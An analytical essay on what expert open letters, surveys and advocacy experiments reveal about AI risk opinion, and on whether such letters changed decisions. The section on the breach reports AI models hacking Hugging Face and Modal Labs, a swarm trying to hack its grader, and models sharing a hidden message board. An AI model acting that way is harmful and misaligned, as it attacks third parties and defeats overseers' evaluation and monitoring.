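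Nobody seems to have measured r for the staff of AI companies, and it surely varies from one claim to another. Nicholas Joseph and Alex Cloud each reported first-hand how much of their work AI models now do. If hundreds of people on different teams report the same thing, they are unlikely to all be making the same mistake. But nobody has observed automated research running out of control, so people who forecast it have to rely on models and arguments, many of which they learned from each other. The letter's signatures are therefore stronger evidence of how far automation has gone than of where it will lead.

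Signatures are also less independent than the beliefs behind them. Baeza-Yates signed the Pause Letter partly because of the other names on it. Conditional signing is good for getting people to speak up, but it makes one person's signature depend directly on others', so it is a poor way to collect independent opinions.

### What surveys of AI researchers show

Unlike an open letter, which shows only who agrees with it, a survey can also count those who disagree and measure how likely respondents think a danger is. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer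 of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities.

These figures are better evidence of opinion in the field than the CAIS Statement, because its signatories gave no probability and people who disagreed had no way to register their disagreement on it. The figures suggest that a typical researcher in 2023 thought catastrophe unlikely but far from impossible. Someone with that view could reasonably sign the CAIS Statement and also refuse to support a ban on superintelligence.

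But surveys have their own selection problem. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and only about 14% took part. Scientific American reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. If others declined for the same reason, the survey exaggerates concern. Roughly 40% of the participants gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If researchers with that view were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 18%. That would still be a substantial minority, but nobody knows whether the bias was that large, or even whether it raised or lowered the figure.

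The wording of a question also matters. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group asks about the same topic in several ways because earlier surveys showed that apparently unimportant differences in wording change people's answers. The group reports the results for each version. A letter has only one wording, which its organisers have usually chosen to attract signatures.

Researchers can seem much less worried when a survey asks a different kind of question. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers wrote about their worries in their own words. Only 3% were most worried about existential risk, and it was not among the ten most common concerns. This is compatible with a median of 5%, because a researcher who thinks AI has a one in twenty chance of destroying humanity may still worry more about misinformation, which is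 already happening. Several of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed seem to have thought this way. The two surveys measure different things, and campaigners on either side can easily quote only the one they prefer.

Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. The median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the kind of people who attend such events, though the questions differed slightly and AI had advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys. A letter's signatories are at least as self-selected as this audience. The AI Impacts figures are three years old, so they are a poor guide to what researchers believe in late 2026.

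### Why experts disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking which ideas from AI safety they knew and how they responded to arguments about risk. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off.

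Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. One explanation is that people become more worried when they learn the arguments. If so, surveys of AI experts as a whole understate how dangerous informed people think AI is, and the views of safety researchers deserve extra weight. Another explanation is that people who are already worried choose to read about AI safety, while those who find the risk implausible spend their time on other things. The correlation is consistent with either explanation.

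The result also makes it hard to count independent opinions. The unconcerned experts may be numerous, but many of them have not examined the main arguments. The concerned experts have, but they have often read the same authors, so they may share the same mistakes. The size of either group is therefore weak evidence by itself. It would be more useful to know how many people changed their minds after studying the arguments carefully, and in which direction.

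### The economists' statement and poll

A poll and an open letter from the summer of 2026 show how a letter can obscure what experts believe. In June the Wall Street Journal polled 16 economists on how AI would affect the economy, and a month later more than 200 economists and AI researchers released the letter *We Must Act Now*.

The economists in the poll agreed that AI would raise productivity but were divided over jobs. Bharat Chandar writes in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that five of them expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a net gain. Chandar was one of the five. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* puts the number expecting a gain at three, which would bring the total to 16.

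The July statement does not mention this disagreement. Its signatories say only that the transformation "could bring risks, including large-scale job displacement", as well as opportunities such as higher living standards. An economist could accept this whatever they had told the Journal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor of MIT both answered the poll, according to MIT Stone Center's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026), and both signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab statement. Acemoglu was among the five who had predicted a net loss of jobs, and Autor was not. Axios thought the organisers had won broad agreement by keeping the text "tight and vague".

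The signatories also differed on what to do. Acemoglu wants to redirect AI away from pursuing human-level systems, which he regards as an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the organisers, told the New York Times that better data was among his highest priorities. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, who objected to the statement, mocked the idea that policymakers must act "before they have any idea what they're doing". His objection has some force, because the signatories called for "guardrails, and institutions" without saying which ones. But they also called for understanding the economics of AI, which answers his objection at least for those who, like Brynjolfsson, mainly want research.

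The poll's answers are also less clear than they look. Chandar explains that people could interpret the question about jobs in several ways. He took it to mean the share of adults of prime working age who have or want a job, over roughly the next 50 years. Others could have been thinking about hours or wages, or about the next five years. He suspects that those who answered "no change" meant a very small change or were very unsure. He also assumed that everything apart from AI would carry on as it is, which he says is certain not to happen. He would hesitate to bet much money on his answer.

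Chandar predicted a loss of jobs because he thinks AI will probably make society so rich that more people will choose to live on income from investments or the government instead of working. He does not expect most people to be unable to find work. A reader who saw only that five economists predicted job losses could easily have counted him among the pessimists.

Both documents leave out the reasons behind people's answers, but the poll at least shows that they disagreed. A larger study, described in Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. Unlike a single list of signatories, it lets readers compare groups with different training and habits of thought.

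Vague wording can also make people seem to change their minds when they have not. The July statement said only that large-scale displacement *could* happen. In August, Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson saw no sign of economy-wide job destruction, although he expected AI to affect entry-level jobs. The headline suggests that he had abandoned an earlier view, but someone can consistently believe that an outcome is unlikely and that governments should prepare for it.

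The identities of the signatories on the economists' list provide useful evidence that the number of names does not capture. Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson had been prominent sceptics about AI, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Platformer. People who have long expected AI to transform the economy would probably have signed a statement like this in any year. When a known sceptic signs, something is more likely to have changed, either in the evidence or in how the sceptic reads it. The range of political views on the list also matters. Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen disagree about a great deal, so they are less likely than two close colleagues to be making the same mistake.

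### Held, widespread or right

A short letter is good evidence that its signatories hold the view it states. *Pacing the Frontier* shows that more than a thousand people at AI companies were willing to ask for tools to slow automated development, so such worries clearly exist inside the industry too. For a long letter, even this inference is risky without interviews or comments to support it.

A poll is a much better measure of how widespread a view is. If 400 employees chosen at random from the leading companies all answered anonymously, the result would be accurate to within about five percentage points, whereas 1,095 signatures are consistent with either 10% or 80% support. But the companies would probably have to cooperate with a poll, and some of the 400 would not reply. A letter needs nobody's permission, which may be why its organisers had signatures rather than a poll.

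Whether the signatories are right depends mostly on what they know and how they came to know it. The number of signatories adds weight to a report of what is happening inside the companies, because many of them saw it separately. It adds much less to a forecast of losing control of AI. Readers can better judge that forecast by studying the arguments for it, such as the calculations that Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors published in September 2026.

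## Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

A letter that relies on its signatories' expertise works only if readers trust them, so signing could weaken the letter if it made them less trusted. Many scientists fear that advocacy will damage their credibility. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate scientists, some of whom worried that advocacy invites accusations of biased science, while others thought warning the public was their duty. Experiments have tested this fear, mostly on American adults and mostly with climate science. Much of the apparent conflict between their results disappears if one separates party politics from policy, and divisive policies from mild ones.

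In most of the experiments, participants read about a scientist, or read something the scientist has supposedly written, and rate how competent or trustworthy that person seems. The researchers randomly assign each participant one version of the text. They often report the difference in average ratings between versions in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary from person to person. If two scientists' average ratings differ by 0.15 standard deviations, a randomly chosen rating of the higher-rated scientist will beat a randomly chosen rating of the other about 54% of the time. With a difference of 0.85, the figure is about 73%.

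### Calls for action and specific policies

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. More than 1,200 American adults read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) describes six versions of the post. In four, Wilson reported a recent finding, explained the risks of climate change, gave the pros and cons of different responses, or called for action in general terms. In the other two, he endorsed either limiting carbon dioxide from coal plants or building more nuclear plants. His credibility fell only when he endorsed nuclear power.

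The scientist lost credibility when he backed nuclear power but not when he backed a limit on coal plants, which was just as specific a policy. PsyPost's interpretation, that Americans object when a scientist backs a specific policy, doesn't explain this difference. Backing nuclear power may have hurt his credibility more because nuclear power divides the people who normally trust climate scientists, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

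The experiment could also have missed small losses of credibility. If the participants were split evenly, about 200 people read each post, and a comparison of two groups that size would detect a true difference of 0.15 standard deviations only about a third of the time. The result is good evidence that general calls for action do not badly damage a scientist's standing, but weak evidence that they do no damage.

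Some of the same researchers then varied the topic as well as the policy. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) had 2,453 American adults read about a scientist who either only gave information or also proposed a solution, which was uncontroversial in one version and controversial in another. The table shows how the scientist's credibility differed from that in the information-only version, using the figures that Beall and colleagues (2019) published after finding errors in their data.

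| Topic | Uncontroversial solution | Controversial solution |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.30 | −0.01 |

The drop for flu was the only statistically significant loss. Both proposals on severe weather raised the scientist's credibility, as did the uncontroversial proposal on climate change.

Beall and colleagues also asked participants about the scientist's motives. People who read the controversial flu proposal thought the scientist was less interested in informing and serving the public, and more driven by political views. Credibility was closely related to how much the scientist seemed to want to serve the public, but hardly at all to how political the scientist seemed. On this topic, participants who thought the scientist wanted to persuade people tended to find the scientist slightly more credible.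 Doubts about who will benefit may therefore harm a scientist's credibility more than obvious campaigning does. That should worry signatories who work for AI companies, because their critics raise those doubts.

The most recent comparison of neutral and advocating texts found that advocacy slightly increased credibility. For *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) adapted an article about replacing garden tiles with plants from a Dutch question-and-answer website. In the neutral version, a fictional professor gave only the facts. In the advocacy version, he told readers to remove their tiles, suggested financial aid for people who wanted to do so, and mentioned that he had removed his own. The 996 readers rated him on nine qualities, including expertise, honesty and concern for society. The advocate scored slightly higher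 (p = 0.005), by roughly 0.18 standard deviations when calculated from the p-value.

Some of that gain may have come from the personal touches, since the professor's largest advantage was in seeming sensitive, and he could say that he followed his own advice. The topic may also have helped, because few people object to plants. Even so, advocacy slightly polarised readers, with those more worried about climate change thinking better of the advocate and those less worried thinking worse of him. His text made readers feel no more called to act than the neutral one did.

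### Protest and arrest

Protesting is a stronger form of advocacy than writing an article. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (*Out of the labs and into the streets*, Royal Society Open Science, 2025) showed 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest, in others he joined it, and the rest did not mention a scientist.

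Fraser's involvement did not change how much people trusted environmental scientists in general. The data were about 38 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which is very strong evidence. The evidence about Fraser himself was much weaker, with a ratio of less than 2. It also compares only joining a protest with endorsing one, because people could not rate Fraser when he was not in the story. The experiment therefore shows little about what Fraser would have gained by not getting involved.

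*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) compared activism with other public engagement. In the first study, 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists, one who went to rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave public talks and interviews. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent, at 5.44 out of 7 against 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They agreed with both scientists' messages about equally.

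The second study had 636 participants and concerned an activist scientist arrested for helping to block a railway. The losses were much larger. Confidence in the scientist's findings fell from 8.15 to 6.71 out of 10 (0.54 standard deviations), and trust in other scientists working on the same subject fell by 0.25 standard deviations. Left-leaning people and those who already trusted science a lot reacted less.

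Those figures probably overstate how much an arrest damages a scientist's credibility. Every participant rated both scientists, which made the contrast obvious. The non-activist was also very appealing, a busy teacher who organised lectures and readily answered students' questions, so part of the gap may be a reward for helpfulness. Thürmer and colleagues point out that participants still rated the activists well overall. But their result for the wider field conflicts with that of Dablander and colleagues, who found no such effect even when the protesters were arrested. The two studies used different comparisons, which may explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested that directly.

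### Party politics

Taking sides between political parties causes the largest losses of credibility. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president the year before, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, if at all.

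The endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to seek information from *Nature*. When participants could choose where to read about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, 37% of Trump supporters who had not heard about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s articles, compared with about 23% of those who had. Hearing about it also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The endorsement did not noticeably improve anyone's opinion of Biden.

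People who had not expected *Nature* to endorse a candidate reacted most strongly. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure of one. Zhang takes this as a sign that people learned something new about the journal and revised their opinion of it. If so, a reputation for neutrality is easy to lose, and someone already known for taking sides would probably lose less trust by doing it again. The experiment measured reactions only just after people read the message, so it does not show how long the distrust lasts.

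In *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science*, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a larger set of experiments. They tested endorsements from the 2020 and 2024 elections on 6,281 people and found that trust in science fell, mainly among moderates and conservatives.

Individual scientists also lose credibility when they are partisan. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included posts based on real tweets. The table shows how much lower each partisan group scored than politically neutral scientists.

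| Scientist's posts | Credibility | Willingness to read their opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

The main results held up with another 2,000 people. The averages don't show how ratings differed by party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican ones. In a survey of 135 journalists, many of them liberal, respondents rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democratic scientists 5% less credible, though the 5% difference could be due to chance.

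In a further experiment, Republicans found economists less credible even when the economists did not mention a party and only shared research that clashed with Republican views. An AI researcher who only publishes test results could therefore lose some trust if those results became politically charged. The 128 scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed expected political posts to reduce credibility more than they did in the experiment on such posts, so researchers may be more cautious than they need to be.

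### How the results fit together

The table puts the experiments side by side, starting with the mildest kind of advocacy. "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| What the scientist or journal did | Study | Change in trust or credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Called for climate action in general | Kotcher and colleagues | No detectable loss |
| Told people to replace garden tiles | van Sebille and colleagues | About +0.18 SD |
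| Went to rallies and wrote to politicians | Thürmer and colleagues | −0.15 SD for competence |
| Endorsed limits on coal plants | Kotcher and colleagues | No detectable loss |
| Endorsed nuclear power | Kotcher and colleagues | A loss for the scientist |
| Joined a protest, compared with endorsing it | Dablander and colleagues | Probably none |
| Was arrested at a blockade | Thürmer and colleagues | −0.54 SD for credibility |
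| Posted strongly partisan messages | Alabrese and colleagues | −11% or −39%, depending on the party |
| Endorsed a presidential candidate | Zhang | −0.85 SD for knowledge, among the other side's supporters |

General calls for action do little or no damage to scientists' credibility. The effect of advocating a specific policy depends on the policy and the audience, and most of the policies tested did no harm. Signalling support for a party reliably lowers trust among people on the other side and raises it little among those who already agree. Being arrested did more damage than going to a rally. Because these are different kinds of behaviour, it is misleading to cite the *Nature* experiment as evidence against signing a letter about safety research, or the Kotcher experiment as evidence that scientists can say whatever they like. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on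 the Kotcher study, warned readers against drawing that second conclusion.

In the experiments, scientists' political involvement also did little to persuade the public. A scientist's presence at the protest did not turn people against oil drilling, and learning of *Nature*'s endorsement changed hardly anyone's mind about Biden. *Science shouldn't be political* concludes from such results that political involvement is worth the lost trust only in rare cases. That seems fair for journals that endorse candidates, but it is much less convincing for mild policy advocacy, where the experiments found little loss of trust.

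### What people say they want

For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. In the survey, 52% agreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy, while 21% disagreed. Slightly fewer, 49%, agreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 23% disagreed. Far more, 83%, agreed that scientists should communicate with the general public.

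An AI researcher who signs a letter is therefore not breaking a rule that most people believe in. But about half the respondents did not support advocacy, and an average across 68 countries can hide large differences within a country. Thürmer and colleagues cite an American survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates. People may also support advocacy by scientists in general but object when they dislike the policy, as happened with nuclear power.

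### From climate scientists to AI letters

None of these experiments involved an AI researcher. Cologna and colleagues told their participants that scientists were people who study subjects such as nature, medicine and history, a description unlikely to make them think of an engineer at OpenAI. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* warns against assuming that the public sees all scientific occupations alike. Readers may trust AI company staff more than climate scientists to know the technology, but less to serve the public.

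Climate change is also an unusually partisan subject in the United States. AI regulation has supporters in both parties, and some from each signed the Superintelligence Statement, so signing a letter about AI does not necessarily suggest loyalty to a party. This could change if one party adopts the cause, and signatories could not remove their names from past news stories.

The experiments also tested one scientist or one journal at a time, whereas an open letter may have a thousand signatories. Each signatory gets much less attention than Dr Wilson did, so the risk to their own credibility is probably lower. But a long list can make a whole profession look as if it has taken a side, and no signatory can prevent that alone. According to Thürmer and colleagues, Kotcher's experiment found no change in trust in climate scientists generally, but it tested a single Facebook post, which is weak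 evidence about the effect of a thousand signatures.

The biggest difference between the experiments and real letters is the audience. Letters such as *Pacing the Frontier* are aimed partly at officials, and none of the experiments tested officials. Participants judged a fictional stranger within minutes. An official who has worked with a researcher for three years knows whether her past answers were accurate, so one signature should change the official's opinion of her less. But officials are usually more partisan than the public and have more reason to look for bias. They may also have to defend their choice of adviser to people who have never met her.

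### The petition against missile defence

The best-known historical example of such harm involves the US National Academy of Sciences. In the 1980s President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down nuclear missiles. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke recalls asking Frank Press in 2006 why the Academy never studied the proposal while Press was its president. Press answered that about 60% of the Academy's members had signed a petition against it, so he believed politicians would dismiss any report from the Academy, even one by a balanced committee.

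Press blamed the petition, though people sometimes tell this story about a different protest, in which thousands of academic scientists pledged to refuse money for missile-defence research. The difference matters for lessons about AI because a petition only states an opinion, whereas refusing money takes a researcher's labour away from a project. If Press was right, stating an opinion was enough to cause the problem.

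Pielke concludes that a potentially valuable independent assessment was never made and that everyone was worse off as a result. That may well be true of the Academy, but the country did get independent expert advice. In 1987 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, published a study of directed-energy weapons, the lasers and particle beams that were among the programme's most ambitious ideas. Its panel concluded that it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could be effective. The society produced this detailed technical assessment even though physicists were prominent among the programme's opponents.

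The study does not completely refute Press. It assessed only one group of technologies, not the whole defence system, and an Academy report might have carried more weight in Washington. But the evidence that the petition prevented such a report is one official's recollection about twenty years later. The Academy never tested Press's prediction that politicians would ignore such a report, and an institution's president may have other reasons to avoid a fight with the White House.

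A simple calculation shows that Press's reasoning is still sound in one respect. If an institution picks 12 experts at random from a group in which 60% have signed a petition, it should expect about seven signatories on the panel, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 60,000. It could choose only non-signatories, but then the other side could complain of bias. If only 4% have signed, as Andrew Trask estimated for the three largest groups of employees behind *Pacing the Frontier*, the chance of a panel without signatories is about 60%. AI is therefore far from the situation Press described, except among the most prominent researchers, who signed at a much higher rate and are the most likely to be invited onto a panel.

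### Deciding whether to sign

A technical researcher can reasonably expect to lose little credibility, if any, by signing a general statement about AI risk. The CAIS Statement is close to the general call for action in Kotcher's experiment. *Pacing the Frontier* is more specific, but its request is mild and it names no party. The Superintelligence Statement is riskier because it demands a contested policy, and people who want AI to develop quickly may trust its signatories less. A letter that endorsed a candidate or attacked one party would be much riskier, and a researcher who wants both sides to believe them should not sign it.

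The researcher's job matters as much as the letter's text. Pielke thinks individual scientists may legitimately choose to be advocates, but that institutions claiming to serve everyone are harmed far more by doing so. Someone who tests models for a government, or chairs a panel that has to judge whether a slowdown is needed, is in some ways closer to an institution than to a private citizen. Officials rely on these experts because the experts have not taken a side on the question. Zhang's finding about surprise suggests that they also have the most trust to lose. They have good reason not to sign a letter about the matter they are judging, even if they fully agree with it.

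Most researchers have no such role, and they can limit the damage to their credibility by being open about what they are doing. Van Sebille and colleagues describe earlier research in which a persuasive tone reduced trust in scientists when it clashed with what the audience expected, but not when the scientists were open about their motives. A signatory could explain in a short published note which claims come from her own work, which are her opinion as a citizen, and whether her employer would benefit. Thürmer and colleagues suggest going further and acting only as a private citizen. This may protect a scientist at a rally, but it works badly for an expert letter, which people read largely because of the signatories' jobs.

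## Whether letters have changed decisions

Even if signing costs a researcher little time or credibility, she may want some evidence that letters achieve anything. Good evidence is rare, because people tend to write letters about a subject when it is already in the news, and officials and companies follow the same news. Four questions help to separate a letter's influence from everything else going on:

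- What did the signatories ask for?
- Who could grant it?
- What did those people do within a year?
- What else could explain it?

A year is an arbitrary limit. Some letters may take longer to affect a decision, but the longer the delay, the more other causes could explain it. Timing alone is weak evidence of influence. A stronger sign is an official quoting the letter when announcing a decision. The strongest is a record from the time showing that the letter changed the official's mind, though such records rarely exist.

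### Three older letters

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed peace terms and Japan had refused them. Truman probably never saw the petition. It was secret, so it had to go through the Army, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it until 1 August, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

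The petition's failure is weak evidence of how many scientists shared its concern. In a poll of 150 people at the same laboratory that month, only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The most popular option, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, though that wording could include bombing a city. But in June a panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, had already told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The petitioners had already given the government the knowledge that made the bomb possible, and secrecy prevented them from appealing to the public.

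In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists in dozens of countries, calling for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. The UN could not stop the tests, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could, and all three had done so by the end of the year. None of them tested again until 1961, and in 1963 they signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones.

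Within a year of Pauling's petition, the Soviet Union and the United States had both moved to suspend nuclear tests, but there were many other causes. Fallout from an American test had sickened Japanese fishermen in 1954, and India's prime minister called for a halt to testing soon afterwards. Adlai Stevenson campaigned on the issue in the 1956 presidential election. The Soviet Union announced its suspension in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that monitoring a ban was technically feasible. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests. The American decision is therefore more closely linked to the technical work on verification than to the petition, although public alarm, which Pauling helped to create, may be why the experts met at all. The petition also put Pauling under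 pressure from a Senate subcommittee, which in 1960 demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures. He refused to give them.

The clearest success is a letter on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One could make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. Within three months of the letter, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had set up the advisory committee the signatories requested, and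 in 1976 the NIH issued rules for the research it funded.

The request worked mainly because the signatories and their peers controlled the research. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had recently developed a practical way to copy recombinant DNA in bacteria, both signed. Most of the work took place in a few university laboratories that depended on public money, and hardly any companies were involved yet. A researcher who ignored the request would later have needed people who had followed it to approve their papers and grants.

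Some of the restraint had begun before the letter. Berg had put off an experiment with a monkey virus after a colleague objected in 1971. But laboratories around the world probably would not have stopped the same two kinds of experiment at the same time without a public request.

AI company employees also do the work they are worried about, but they do not decide whether it goes ahead. The physicists who pledged to refuse money for missile defence could likewise withhold only their own labour. An AI researcher who stops work can be replaced, and the computers belong to an employer who answers to investors. If Asilomar is a precedent for AI, it is a better one for an agreement between the companies' leaders than for a petition from their staff.

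### The Pause Letter

No laboratory announced the six-month halt that the Pause Letter called for, and no government imposed one. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he said lacked technical nuance.

The Pause Letter influenced what politicians talked about. Three weeks after it appeared, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published their own open letter. They disagreed with some of the Pause Letter's more alarmist claims but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed more political attention, and they called for an international summit. This is unusually good evidence of influence because the politicians themselves named the Pause Letter.

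Attention can also do harm. Mowshowitz came to regret welcoming the letter because it gave opponents something to mock and, he thinks, weakened the CAIS Statement. The second claim is hard to test. The statement came only two months after the letter, and the heads of the leading companies still signed it.

Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, which shows that the Pause Letter had not made such proposals impossible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he linked to the Pause Letter and wrote that the idea had "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he also stressed that pacing did not mean halting training, which suggests he still thought it unwise to sound like the 2023 signatories.

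### The CAIS Statement

Nobody could grant the CAIS Statement's request, because it did not contain one. It can be judged only by whether officials took up its priority, and several quoted or paraphrased it:

- In June 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that scientists had declared AI a threat to humanity on a par with nuclear war, and that the world must take their warnings seriously.
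- In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament. She went on to propose an international panel on AI like the one on climate change.
- In October British prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted it in the speech that announced Britain's AI Safety Institute, a few days before he hosted the Bletchley Park summit.

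It is much less clear that the statement changed what any of them did. In April, Sunak had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. On 24 May, six days before the statement, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office said they had discussed "existential threats". He announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement. That is very little time to plan a summit in response, so the statement probably helped him justify an idea he already had. This fits the claim that expert letters give officials political cover to act.

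Quoting a statement commits officials to very little, and the letters' effect also seems to have faded. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave much less attention to extreme risks, and in the same month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### The Superintelligence Statement

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition that only governments could impose. A year later, no major government had imposed one. Senator Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to ban superintelligence, but he cited warnings from company insiders as his reason, not the statement.

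The closest thing to progress came at the United Nations in September 2026, when Finland, Norway and 20 other countries jointly declared that people must keep control of AI. Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed that week's speeches on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2025 statement. Aguirre wrote that AI products were "escaping containment and committing crimes", but he did not mention the 2025 statement, although he had good reason to claim some credit.

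The statement's main term, "superintelligence", has since become harder to use in Washington. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Read literally, a ban on superintelligence would now cover ordinary AI systems such as customer-service chatbots.

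### The breach that came a week earlier

The effect of *Pacing the Frontier* is particularly hard to isolate because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, only a week before the letter appeared. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just been released, and a more capable research system. Axios reported that they had also attacked at least one other company, Modal Labs.

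Later findings made the incident look worse. Amodei, citing an investigation by METR, which tests AI models, described a swarm of agents that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had also trained models for months with access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the breach.

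Anyone who slowed down or proposed a law after July may therefore have been reacting to the breach, the letter or both. If OpenAI had an 85% chance of pausing because of the breach alone, and a 90% chance with both, the letter raised the chance by five percentage points. Knowing that OpenAI paused would hardly help us tell whether the true figure was five, zero or fifteen.

Observers who changed their minds gave different reasons. Mowshowitz had opposed forcing laboratories to slow down, but came to think that OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe problems. He attributed this change to the breach and other disclosures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who publishes forecasts about AI, became more optimistic that companies and governments would choose wisely, largely because of the letter. But he was forecasting decisions that other people would make.

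The letter was also less independent of the companies than it looked. The day after it came out, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. If OpenAI helped write the letter, the company's later pauses are weak evidence that it gave in to outside pressure.

Even the vocabulary of "pacing" is older than the letter. Anthropic had already argued in research published in June that the world lacked tools to deliberately pace AI development, as Nolan reported. Amodei later used the word in his essay, and Guterres called for "responsible pacing" at the UN in September. The letter probably helped to spread the term, but at least one of the companies was already discussing the idea.

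### What Washington did with the request

As of December 2026, the US government has mostly refused to support the international effort that the signatories requested, though it may offer more support before the year ends.

At the UN in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. In early October, The Star reported that Trump had also turned down proposals to work with China (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

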